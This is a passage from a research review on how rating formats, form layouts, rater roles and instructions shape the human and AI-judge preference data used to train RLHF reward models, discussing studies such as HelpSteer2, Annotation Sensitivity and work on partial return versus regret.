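Bansal and colleagues also asked whether the format affects which trained model looks better. They trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, using GPT-3.5's judgments because they had too few human ones. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca generated 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it rated highest. Human raters then judged the selected answers against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

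| How people judged the picks | Gain from the reward model trained on comparisons | Gain from the one trained on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Scores | 4.3 points | 5.0 points |

Each gain is the increase in the share of prompts on which the chosen answer beat DaVinci-003's, compared with choosing an Alpaca answer at random. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each format favors the model trained on it. But with 553 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the 0.7-point lead under scoring is negligible. The 5.9-point lead under comparisons is harder to attribute to chance. A more cautious reading is that training on comparisons helped when people compared answers and made no difference when they scored them.

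The pattern also appeared when Bansal and colleagues turned the scores into comparisons before training, so the choice of loss doesn't seem to explain it. Whatever the cause, a developer who trains and tests with comparisons may report twice the improvement they would have measured with scores.

### The same raters in both formats

Raters in Nvidia's HelpSteer2 project scored and compared each pair of answers in the same sitting, which avoided the problem of separate panels. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in the two helpfulness scores and the strength of the preference. "Slightly better" most often came with a gap of one point (58.0% of cases), and strong preferences nearly always came with a gap of three or four points (93.4%). In 7.4% of cases, the scores differed but the combined comparison showed no preference, which they attribute to raters who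 disagreed and cancelled each other out.

The design makes agreement between the formats easy, so this result is weaker evidence against Bansal and colleagues than it appears. A rater who has just scored two answers 3 and 2 is unlikely to choose the second a minute later, if only to avoid looking careless. The correlation also comes from cleaned data, which averaged the three most similar judgments and excluded the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart. Before this cleaning, agreement among raters on the comparisons was 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Separate panels and single judgments exaggerate the difference between formats, while one sitting and cleaned averages understate it, so an ordinary rater's consistency probably lies somewhere between the two results.

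Even in this favorable setting, the formats were not interchangeable, since raters often preferred one of two answers with equal scores. In early tests, Wang and colleagues derived comparisons from the score differences, but reward models trained on these did worse than models trained on comparisons made directly by raters. They suspect that score differences miss small preferences because people who score answers one at a time aren't thinking about which of two is better.

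The best reward model trained on scores got 93.0 on the RewardBench test, only slightly higher than the 92.7 for the best one trained on comparisons alone. Training the score-based model further on the comparisons raised its result to 93.7. This suggests that each format contains information the other lacks, although some of the gain may come from the extra training.

The two kinds of reward model are similarly accurate, but their rewards can't be read in the same way. A model trained on scores gives rewards that mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means "perfectly helpful", as on the raters' form. Rewards from Nvidia's best model, which finished its training on comparisons, ran from −33.5 to about 2.7 on the same test. Comparisons fix only the gaps between rewards, so a developer who wants to discard every answer below "mostly helpful" can set that cutoff only with a model trained on scores.

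### Choosing the best and the worst

Best–worst scaling is a compromise between a full ranking and a single choice. The rater sees several items, usually four, and names only the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, this settles the order of five of the six pairs, all except B and C. An item's score is the share of times raters chose it as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst.

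In 2017, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad compared best–worst scaling with a rating scale by having people judge how positive or negative words and short phrases sounded. With the same total number of judgments, best–worst scaling gave significantly more repeatable results. This would be expected if thresholds cause much of the inconsistency in ratings, since raters don't need thresholds to pick a best and a worst item. They also don't have to invent an order for the middle of a list, as OpenAI's raters did when ranking up to nine answers.

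Asking raters to compare four answers has the same drawbacks as other comparisons. Raters can pick a best answer even when all four are dangerous, so their choice doesn't show whether that answer is safe. Reading four long chatbot answers before choosing is also harder than reading four short phrases.

### The same question on five screens

The clearest evidence that the layout of a labeling form can change people's judgments comes from a study of tweets rather than chatbot answers. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), 917 Americans labeled 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone read the same definitions and examples. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, and about three people labeled each tweet in each layout.

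| Layout | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

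These differences are much better evidence than the 500 pairs from Alpaca, because assignment was random and each layout had roughly 9,000 judgments of each kind. Raters gave the fewest labels of either kind when both were on one screen, where they could tick one box and move on. Separate screens made them answer both questions. Kern and colleagues suspect that most developers use the single screen, since it takes the fewest clicks.

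The order of the labels also mattered. When raters went through all the tweets for one label and then again for the other, they used a label less often if it came second, by 4.6 points for offensive language and 1.7 points for hate speech. Kern and colleagues suggest that raters were tired by the second round. If so, a "no" late in the session partly reflects inattention, but a classifier is trained on it as if it were a careful judgment that the tweet is harmless.

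The researchers trained separate classifiers on the labels from each layout, ten times each to average out random variation, and tested each classifier on labels from all five layouts. The classifiers trained on single-screen labels were the least accurate at detecting offensive language, at 77.2% compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. (The measure averages the accuracy on tweets with the label and tweets without it.) For hate speech, accuracy ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%, and the single-screen classifiers were not the least accurate.

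Kern and colleagues found that classifiers did no better on test labels from the layout they were trained on than on labels from other layouts. This is evidence against a strong effect on training, because classifiers should have done best on their own layout if each layout gave "offensive" its own meaning and they learned it. The layouts seem to have changed how readily people applied the labels more than which kinds of tweets they applied them to. That still matters to a developer who uses the labels to judge how often a chatbot produces offensive text, or to decide where to set a filter.

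### Which answer comes first

Nvidia's raters preferred the answer they read second in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, perhaps because of the reading order or because stronger models wrote more of the second answers. The comparison format didn't create this difference, since the helpfulness scores show it too: the second answer scored higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%. Stronger second answers would easily explain both results, but so would raters being more generous to whatever they read second, because they also scored the answers in sequence. Showing each pair in both orders to different raters would have settled the question.

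Researchers can test this more easily with AI judges, language models that rate answers in place of people. They show the judge the same pair in both orders and check whether its verdict changes. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), four models compared how well text passages answered a search query, and 24% to 45% of their verdicts changed with the order. Even when one passage was the best available and the other was unacceptable, the models failed to separate them in nearly a third of cases. Newer models do better: in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where the judges compared research ideas, GPT-5.6 Sol kept its verdict in at least 89.0% of comparisons on every criterion and Claude Opus 4.8 in at least 80.3%. The tasks differ, so the figures don't measure the improvement precisely.

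When an AI judge picks a different winner after the two answers are swapped, developers usually record a tie. "Tie" therefore means something different for AI judges than for people. Bansal and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 tied 47.1% of its comparisons and human raters tied 30.9%, and they describe the model as hedging more than people do. But their instructions only let GPT-3.5 pick one answer or the other, so its ties are pairs where its pick changed with the order. A training objective that counts a tie as half a vote for each answer will treat such a pair the same as one that a person read closely and judged equal.

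### Whether AI judges are as sensitive to the format

No one seems to have published a replication of Bansal and colleagues' experiment using human raters in 2025 or 2026. The follow-ups have used AI judges, which are cheap enough to run on the same question in many formats.

In the 2023 experiment, GPT-3.5's scores agreed with its comparisons on 42% of about 42,000 pairs. That is slightly higher than the human figure, but GPT-3.5 produced so many ties that chance alone would give 38%. Relative to chance, its scores and comparisons agreed even less than those of the two human panels, even though GPT-3.5 was a single judge.

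In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, score answers from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. Its scores conflicted with its comparisons in 23.3% of pairs, counting a tie in one format and a winner in the other as a conflict. This figure may be lower partly because they balanced their test set to cover every score level equally, so it contained fewer near-equal pairs than Alpaca's answers did.

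They then asked the judge for scores on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, and averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. This average keeps information that a single score loses, since a judge that outputs a 4 may have been almost as likely to output a 5. Conflicts fell to 14.9%. More than a third of the original conflicts therefore came from limiting the judgment to five categories, not from judging the responses differently in the two formats. Human raters have no such probabilities to average, but the same limit must cause some of the ties in their scores.

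The formats also differ in how easily style can sway a judge. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers that an AI judge had already evaluated and rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering, while trying to keep its quality unchanged. Across four open models, the judge then preferred the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when it compared the two, but in only 9% when it scored each separately.

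In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues used answers that all followed a set of formatting instructions, which a program could check. The judges had to rate only whether the answers followed these instructions, so every pair should have been a tie. When the judges scored the answers, both answers got the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model. When they compared the answers directly, they chose the tie option in only 2% to 7% of pairs. Judges seem to look for a difference when they compare answers directly, and to choose by style when the quality is equal.

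Tripathi and colleagues correctly conclude that scores are more robust, but some of this robustness could come from scores missing small differences. A judge that gives nearly every decent answer a 6 is hard to sway, but its scores give little information about which answers are better. Nvidia's data showed the same trade-off, with comparisons revealing preferences that equal scores had hidden. Whether those small preferences are useful depends on whether they concern quality or tone.

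Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) ran the best-designed follow-up, *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*. They returned to the tweets and had seven language models label the same 3,000 under 12 task designs. The designs varied whether the model labeled offensive language and hate speech together or separately, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. The researchers also ran each design three times unchanged, a repeat that Bansal and colleagues' experiment lacked. Median agreement was 0.91 between identical runs and 0.76 between designs, so changing the design affected the labels well beyond the models' random variation.

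The form's design affected the models' labels more than it had affected people's. Across the designs that didn't ask for confidence, the share of tweets the models labeled offensive had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 3.3 across the human raters' five layouts. For hate speech, the figures were 5.1 and 2.7. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of designs weren't identical.

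The effects on people and models sometimes ran in opposite directions, which makes it harder to use one to predict the other. Asking for both labels together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 percentage points but raised the models' share by 2.7. The models also differed from one another, with three finding more hate speech and four finding less when shown six tweets at once. Reiter and colleagues conclude that a developer has to test each combination of model and design, because human pretests and results from another model are not enough. A dataset that combines human and AI labels from the same form may therefore mix two meanings of "offensive".

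Low agreement is not necessarily the fault of the rating format. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two people who compared the same research ideas in the same format gave exactly the same verdict only 44.0% of the time, hardly more than the 40.6% agreement between formats in 2023. They gave opposite verdicts in only 10.0% of cases, because most of their disagreements involved a tie. The sample was small and the task was different, but the result shows how little agreement to expect when raters have three options and the items are close.

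### Forcing a choice between two reasonable answers

Some disagreement between formats arises because raters have more than one acceptable response and the form takes only one. Suppose raters have to decide whether a chatbot's joke is toxic, Yes or No. Twenty percent think only Yes is reasonable, 30% think only No is, and 50% think that either could be right depending on the audience. A form that requires one response is a forced choice. If f is the share of undecided raters who pick Yes, then

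share of Yes = 0.2 + 0.5f

If raters who could go either way pick Yes 20% of the time, the overall result is 30% Yes. If they pick it 90% of the time, the result is 65% Yes, even though no one's opinion of the joke has changed. A cautious company might tell raters to click Yes when in doubt, and another might give no instruction.

The same arithmetic applies to a comparison, with "A is better" in place of Yes. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the reward gap is −0.85 if 30% of raters choose "A is better" and 0.62 if 65% do. So the habits of undecided raters can reverse which answer gets the higher reward.

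Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, recommend asking raters to select every option they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. In the example, 70% of raters would include Yes and 80% would include No, whatever their habits when forced to choose. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out the model behind this:

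O = F E θ

Here θ lists the share of raters who would choose each response set if they were careful, E describes how often lapses of attention turn one set into another, F describes how raters pick a single option from their set, and O is the distribution of forced choices that the developer sees. The developer can't recover θ from O alone, because a result of 30% Yes could come from the raters above or from a group in which 30% accept only Yes and 70% accept only No.

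This matters when developers choose an AI judge by how well it matches human ratings. Suppose the undecided raters above pick Yes 20% of the time, so the human result is 30% Yes. One AI judge has the same response sets as the raters but picks Yes 90% of the time when undecided, so it reports 65% Yes. Another judge is never undecided and reports 30% Yes. A developer would choose the second judge because it matches the human result. But suppose the developer wants to block any joke that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic. Seventy percent of the raters could reasonably call this one toxic, and the first judge's response sets give the same figure, but the second judge would put it at 30% and let the joke through.

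In tests with 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that a judge chosen by forced-choice ratings could perform as much as 31% worse than one chosen by response sets. The typical gap was smaller, and the 31% figure depends on treating response sets as the right standard. That standard makes sense for a filter that should catch anything people might reasonably object to, but less sense when someone has to make a single decision, since a judge that labels everything debatable isn't much help.

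A simpler remedy for Yes-or-No questions is to add a third option, "Maybe", and instruct raters always to use it when both Yes and No are reasonable. A tie button doesn't do the same for comparisons, because a rater may be torn between "A is better" and "tie" while being sure that B isn't better, and neither button records this.

No experiment described here measures a mismatch directly, which would require finding out what each rater meant by an answer and comparing that with what the training objective assumes. Bansal and colleagues and Nvidia's researchers compared one format with another, so their results can show that judgments depend on the format, but not which format records them correctly. Kern and colleagues showed that the layout changes the labels, and they declined to treat any layout as the true one. Response sets come closest because they record an opinion that a forced choice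 hides, but two raters who each select both Yes and No may still have different ideas of what counts as reasonable or what "toxic" means.

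## Experiments on which question raters think they are answering

Raters who compare the same two answers on the same form can each be answering a different question. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the lyrics of a popular song. Answer A leaves in the swear words, and answer B replaces them with asterisks. One rater chooses A because they like it more, and another because they expect most users to like it more. A third chooses B because the guidelines discourage swearing, and a fourth because they don't want chatbots to swear in front of children.

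### Three roles for a rater

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that developers might want raters to play. Under the extension model, raters stand in for developers who don't have time to judge every answer. "A is better" then means the developers would choose A. If the developers look at the pair and disagree, they have no reason to keep the rater's choice.

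Under the evidence model, raters tell developers something new to them. This can be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or a community's view, such as whether most people in it find swearing in lyrics offensive. Developers who disagree with a rater should still take the rating into account, as they would any other evidence.

Under the authority model, raters decide how the system should behave, and their decision binds the developers even if nobody can show that it is correct. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature". A single rater has no such authority, but a group might if it represents the public and the developers agree to accept its decisions.

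If six of ten raters choose A, the Bradley–Terry loss sets the gap between the two rewards at 0.4, whichever role the raters had in mind. Under the extension model, some of the raters guessed wrong, and the developers can find out which by judging the pair themselves. On a question of fact, if each rater is independently right 60% of the time and both answers were equally likely to be correct beforehand, the vote makes A 69% likely to be correct. A vote of 600 to 400 would make A almost certain to be correct, but the reward gap would still be 0.4. If the developers want to know what a community thinks, 60% is the answer, and a larger sample only makes it more precise. Under the authority model, A might win, although Coyne leaves open whether a majority should decide. The Bradley–Terry loss therefore fits a poll of opinion much better than the other cases.

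Developers can word the question to show raters which role they want them to take. For extension, Coyne suggests "Which best fits company policy?" For evidence, developers could ask whether most people would find an answer offensive, or whether it is true "given what you know". For authority, they could ask whether the system should be able to produce the answer at all. An instruction such as "Evaluate whether this output is offensive" fits all three roles.

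Researchers on published projects have wanted different things from their raters. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff when hiring raters. Their instructions told raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater who read this might not know whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own idea of harm, though the researchers' other guidance and their answers to questions may have settled some cases. Anthropic let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them for agreement. Choosing a response therefore meant something closer to "OpenAI's researchers would choose this" in the InstructGPT project and "I find this more helpful" in Anthropic's.

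Coyne argues that unclear instructions produce a mixture of guesses about company policy, reports on independent standards and personal decisions, and that this may partly explain why raters often disagree. This is plausible but untested, because Coyne classified projects by their published descriptions and did not ask raters what they thought they were doing. Coyne calls for experiments on how instructions affect raters. Raters also disagree for many other reasons, including different thresholds and inattention.

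### Judging the result or the decision

Two raters who accept the same role and want the same things can still judge behavior differently when it unfolds over several steps. RLHF can also train robots and game-playing programs, for which raters usually compare two short stretches of behavior. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two ways of comparing them. A rater can go by partial return, the total reward collected during the stretch, or by regret, the amount by which the behavior fell short of the best available choices. When chance plays no part,

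regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given position.

The two can favor different behavior. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery vehicle on a grid. It loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for collecting a coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose the destination is six moves away, so the best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. One vehicle drives three squares straight towards it, while another drives three squares in the opposite direction and picks up a coin on the last one.

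| | Straight towards the destination | Away, for the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −2 |
| Best total still possible | −3 + 47 = 44 | −2 + 41 = 39 |
| Regret | 0 | 5 |

The detour is one point better by partial return and five points worse by regret. If the probability of each choice is a logistic function of these gaps, 73% of raters who judge by partial return will choose the detour, and more than 99% of raters who judge by regret will choose the direct route. A reward model that assumes partial return can fit the popularity of the direct route only through the rewards it assigns to what happened on those three squares. It may assign value to the squares themselves, or a negative reward to coins.

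A rater who judges by partial return can also approve of a car speeding towards a brick wall, as long as the clip ends before the crash. In another example from Knox and colleagues, someone buys a lottery ticket and wins. Buying the ticket was a poor decision despite the excellent outcome, because it cost more than it was worth on average.

When Knox and colleagues collected preferences from people on a grid-world task, regret predicted them better than partial return did. They also prove that regret has a theoretical advantage. Suppose each move earned 1 point instead of costing 1. Partial return would give the same preferences between any two stretches of equal length, since both totals would rise by the same amount. But the best behavior would now be to drive around forever without delivering anything, so preferences based on regret would change. They therefore contain information that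 preferences based on partial return lack. However, the regret model assumes that raters can recognize the best course of action, which is less likely when they know little about the task.

Most training objectives for such tasks nevertheless assume partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if raters judge by regret instead, the reward model learns how far each action falls short of the best one. If it learns this perfectly, the best action in every position scores 0 and all others score less, so a system that maximizes the score still behaves correctly.

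Small errors in the learned scores can spoil this. If the scores around any loop on the map add up to more than 0, the vehicle will circle that loop forever. If the scores around every loop add up to less than 0, it will try to end the task even when it should keep going. In simulations, Knox and colleagues found that the mistaken assumption was "not ruinous" on average, but they warn that this bias towards or against ending a task is arbitrary.

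The difference matters less for chatbots, because developers usually treat a whole answer as a single action and ignore the rest of the conversation. Knox and colleagues show that both assumptions then lead to the same algorithm. But the scores can still mean different things. For example, asking the user to clarify a vague request achieves nothing by itself but may lead to a much better conversation. If raters take this into account, the score includes that benefit, and always choosing the highest-scoring answer makes sense. If they judge only the text in front of them, the chatbot will learn to ask too few questions.

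### Steering raters towards one rule

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried steering people towards the rule that a training objective assumes, whereas researchers usually try to make the objective fit the way people judge. They taught everyone the delivery game and its rewards, then asked them to compare pairs of short paths. Because everyone had learned the same rewards, the researchers knew which path each rule favored.

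The experiments tested three methods. In the first, 39 people saw each path's partial return next to it, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers. In the second, 10 people learned to calculate partial return and 10 learned to calculate the best total still possible, which ranks two paths the same way as regret when both start in the same place. Both groups practised with feedback and also learned what to ignore. Another 10 people had no such training. The third method changed only the question. Nine people were asked "Which path do you prefer?", nine "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and nine "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

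The table shows how often people's choices matched the intended rule. The last column shows whether rewards learned from their choices produced near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from people who had not been steered toward that rule.

| Method | Intended rule | Match without steering | Match with steering | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
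| Showing the numbers | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Changing the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

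Showing raters the numbers worked for both rules, but only as a proof of concept, because calculating the numbers requires the true rewards, and a developer who knew those would not need raters.

Training people on either rule also brought their choices closer to that rule. People trained on partial return followed regret less closely than untrained people did. This suggests that training did more than teach them the rewards more thoroughly, which should have made their choices fit both rules better. However, the training groups also saw different questions. Those trained on partial return had to say which path had the "highest score so far", while untrained people said which they preferred. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the question.

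People learned a rule in the delivery vehicle game, then compared paths in a new spaceship game with different rewards. Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the failure to fatigue, because regret is harder to work out. On seven-point scales, people trained in regret found it harder to stay focused than those trained in partial return (2.4 against 1.2, where 7 is "very difficult") and rated their own skill at the calculation lower (4.6 against 6.0). There may also have been less room for improvement, because untrained people already followed regret in 72.9% of their choices. Teaching people to judge decisions by intuition might work better than teaching them to calculate, but the study did not test this.

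Changing the question had a smaller effect, and only the shift towards partial return was statistically significant. Even then, people's choices still depended partly on where each path was leading, which the words "immediate outcomes" were meant to exclude. In every experiment, the choices of untrained people who said which path they preferred matched regret more often than partial return. Partial return, which most objectives assume, therefore described what people meant by "prefer" less well than regret did.

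A follow-up added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. Entering one could be a good decision that turned out badly, so judging the decision was no longer the same as judging the result. The researchers asked 10 people which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping to make them consider where the vehicle had ended up, luck included. The question instead moved people significantly towards judging the decision. The question about "better decision-making" had no significant effect, and matches with regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2%. The researchers had chosen their wordings for the original question experiment by a ranked-choice vote among themselves, and these results show how poorly experts can predict how raters will understand a question.

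Following the rule more closely didn't always lead to better rewards. People trained in partial return followed it well, but the rewards learned from their choices performed worse than those from untrained people. This contradicts the statement in the paper's conclusion that all the training led to better rewards. The likely cause is the choice of paths, because choices based on partial return don't show whether the vehicle should finish or keep driving unless enough of the pairs include a path that ends early. Performance improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons of this kind. In the new game, training in regret did not change people's choices, yet the learned rewards improved. That improvement may be partly luck, since the researchers judged it by looking at performance curves from small groups.

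The experiments have other limitations. The significance tests treat each choice as independent, but each person in the small groups made about 50 choices, so the evidence is weaker than if every choice had come from a different person. The researchers also excluded people who failed a comprehension check or preferred the worst possible outcome. In the training experiment, this removed 9 of 19 untrained people but only 1 of 11 trained in regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. In the question experiment, it removed 33 of 60 people. All the tasks took place in small grid worlds with known rewards, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between these rules largely disappear for most language-model training, which involves single answers. They expect the method to be more useful for longer tasks.

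### Ratings meant to teach

Raters may also choose an answer for the effect they hope it will have. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite two studies by Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool, published in 2024 and 2025, on people who believe their responses will train an AI. These people often change their responses, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach the system a norm they want it to follow.

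For example, a rater who enjoys a sarcastic answer might choose the polite one because they don't think chatbots should be sarcastic. This rating is misleading if the developer wants to know which answers users will enjoy, but it is what the form should collect if the developer wants raters to decide how chatbots should behave, in which case the rater's own enjoyment is irrelevant. Coyne's question about whether a system should be able to produce an answer invites raters to teach the system in this way, while "Which do you prefer?" leaves them to decide whether to teach it or report what they enjoy.

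Raters who are trying to teach the system can also exaggerate the strength of their preferences. A rater who thinks one answer is only slightly more polite might click "significantly better" to push the system harder toward politeness. A loss that uses grades then counts the click as a large difference in quality, though it reflects how much the rater wants the system to change. Careful raters may be especially likely to do this, since they think about what their ratings are for.

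In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that what raters believe a system can do affects their preferences. In the delivery game, a vehicle that hits a sheep loses 50 points and its trip ends. A short route past a sheep is best for a vehicle that never makes a mistake, but a rater who expects the vehicle to swerve might prefer a longer way round. Two raters could therefore choose different routes even though they value coins, sheep and deliveries in the same way, and the reward model would treat this as a difference in values.

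### What instructions settle and what developers disclose

Developers try to settle such questions with written instructions, which Lambert says have to be highly detailed to get the most out of human data. Even detailed instructions leave raters with judgments to make. Maarten Buyl and colleagues studied how raters apply principles such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that this study found raters have a lot of discretion in interpreting the principles and often judge differently. In the lyrics example, A is more helpful and B is arguably less harmful. A rater told to value both still has to decide which matters more here, and their click won't record why they chose as they did.

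Training could reduce this discretion, but many raters seem to get little of it. *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), a set of slides for survey researchers, describes a common practice in which raters receive a PDF of instructions, get no feedback or chance to ask questions, and start work immediately, with quality checks later. The people in the delivery game, by contrast, practised on a dozen pairs with explanations of why one path was better. OpenAI's researchers answered InstructGPT raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and Anthropic used a Slack channel for the same purpose. Coyne sees Anthropic's channel as slightly inconsistent with wanting raters' independent judgment, because discussing hard cases with raters makes their judgment less independent. That is true, but without such discussion raters might misunderstand the task altogether.

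Outsiders usually can't check how a company has struck this balance. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, analyzed OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards, focusing on how developers select and instruct raters. They concluded that current disclosure is too limited for outsiders to properly evaluate whose values deployed systems reflect. Their analysis covers only one company, so it can't show whether others disclose more.

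D'Alonzo and colleagues compare RLHF to a survey, because it collects and combines judgments, and to content moderation, because it determines what a system may produce and developers tell raters in advance what good behavior is. The second comparison suggests that raters have less freedom than Buyl and colleagues found, but both can be right, because instructions can exclude many answers and still leave raters to decide between two that the rules allow. An outsider who hasn't seen the instructions can't tell whether "70% of raters preferred A" describes public opinion or a company's success in explaining its policy.

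### Whether steering raters distorts what they care about

If developers train raters to apply a rule, the raters may stop reporting what they care about. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their methods change only how people express their values. Someone can care about coins and deliveries as before and still honestly answer either "Which path has scored more so far?" or "Which path was the better decision?" On this view, developers who steer raters are telling them which of the two questions to answer.

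The reply is reasonable, but the experiments could not test it. Everyone had learned the rewards from the researchers, so the choices reflected assigned values rather than personal ones. The people trained in partial return also had considerable doubts about the rule. When the researchers asked participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 for "always disagreed" to 7 for "always agreed", the average was only 4.2 for partial return, compared with 6.3 for regret. The partial return group still applied the rule in about three quarters of their choices.

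The drawback could be greater with chatbots. Suppose a developer trains raters to judge only whether an answer solves the user's immediate problem. A rater who thinks a student should learn to solve the next problem alone would have to set that view aside and choose the answer that does the homework. Narrowing the question this way would remove the mismatch, because the reward model would correctly interpret the rating as a judgment about the immediate problem, but the rating would give it no information about the rater's concern.

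Whether that is acceptable depends on the rater's role. If raters stand in for the developers, the ratings aren't supposed to measure the raters' own concerns, and training them in the company's rule makes the ratings more accurate. Coyne argues that if raters are supposed to represent the public, calibrating them with worked examples suppresses the independence that gives their decisions authority. A developer could still ask these raters to judge the decision rather than the immediate result, but would have to let them decide what makes a decision good.

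## What repeated and conflicting annotations show

If a rater scores the same chatbot answer twice and the scores are far apart, at least one score doesn't reflect a settled opinion of the answer. Most preference datasets can't show this, because raters rarely see anything twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two datasets in which the same people had rated identical or very similar material. They argue that many of the ratings developers train on don't express a preference.

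### One answer, several scores

The first dataset is PRISM, the source of the exchange about the South African president. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the answers by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100, but raters didn't see the number and had no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

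Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated. In 136 of them (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one step on a seven-point scale. One rater typed "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and gave this exchange scores of 10, 50 and 100. An accurate answer about whether you can bury a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure hunt) got scores of 89 and 15.

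Of the 136 conflicts, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. In about half the cases, the rater was scoring two different answers and may have had a good reason to prefer one. Of the 65 conflicts with identical answers, 44 were exact repeats, with both answers coming from the same model.

The figure for the typical rater is less reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%. The median figure probably comes from a much larger pool described in an appendix, with 43,933 pairs and an inconsistency rate of 54.9%. A pool of that size almost certainly includes different answers to the same prompt, which raters had no reason to score alike.

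### Four classes of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 exact repeats with conflicting scores into four classes, each with its own treatment.

| Class | What it means | Share of the 44 | Average gap in points | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no preference to report | 56.8% | 36.5 | Exclude the rating or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | 31.8% | 33.1 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
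| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the answer or misunderstood the task | 9.1% | 31.0 | Fix the form or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view that hasn't settled yet | 2.3% | 22.0 | Train on it |

The conflicting scores for "Hello" fell into the first class, which is named after survey research on people who answer without having an opinion. A typical case of the second class is a model's neutral reply when asked whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. The same rater gave it an 87 and a 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. In one measurement artifact, the model only repeated the user's words, and the rater gave this a 1 and a 47. The only genuine preference was a 63 and an 85 for a model that agreed with a political statement.

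These percentages describe only ratings that conflicted. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because the scores were at least 15 points apart, and they don't report how many exact repeats got similar scores. So the 57% doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among all human ratings, or even among repeated ratings. The 25 non-attitudes make up 3.7% of the 683 pairs the researchers started with.

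The classes also depend on the researchers' judgment, since nobody asked the raters what they had been thinking. For each case, Ghafouri and colleagues considered the type of content, the quality of the answer and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. They decided that nobody could hold one about a greeting, so they classed all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. The close link between content and class therefore follows largely from how they assigned the classes, although they cite it as evidence that the classes are meaningful. The other seven non-attitudes concerned factual questions. None concerned values or opinions, where a missing preference would worry a developer more.

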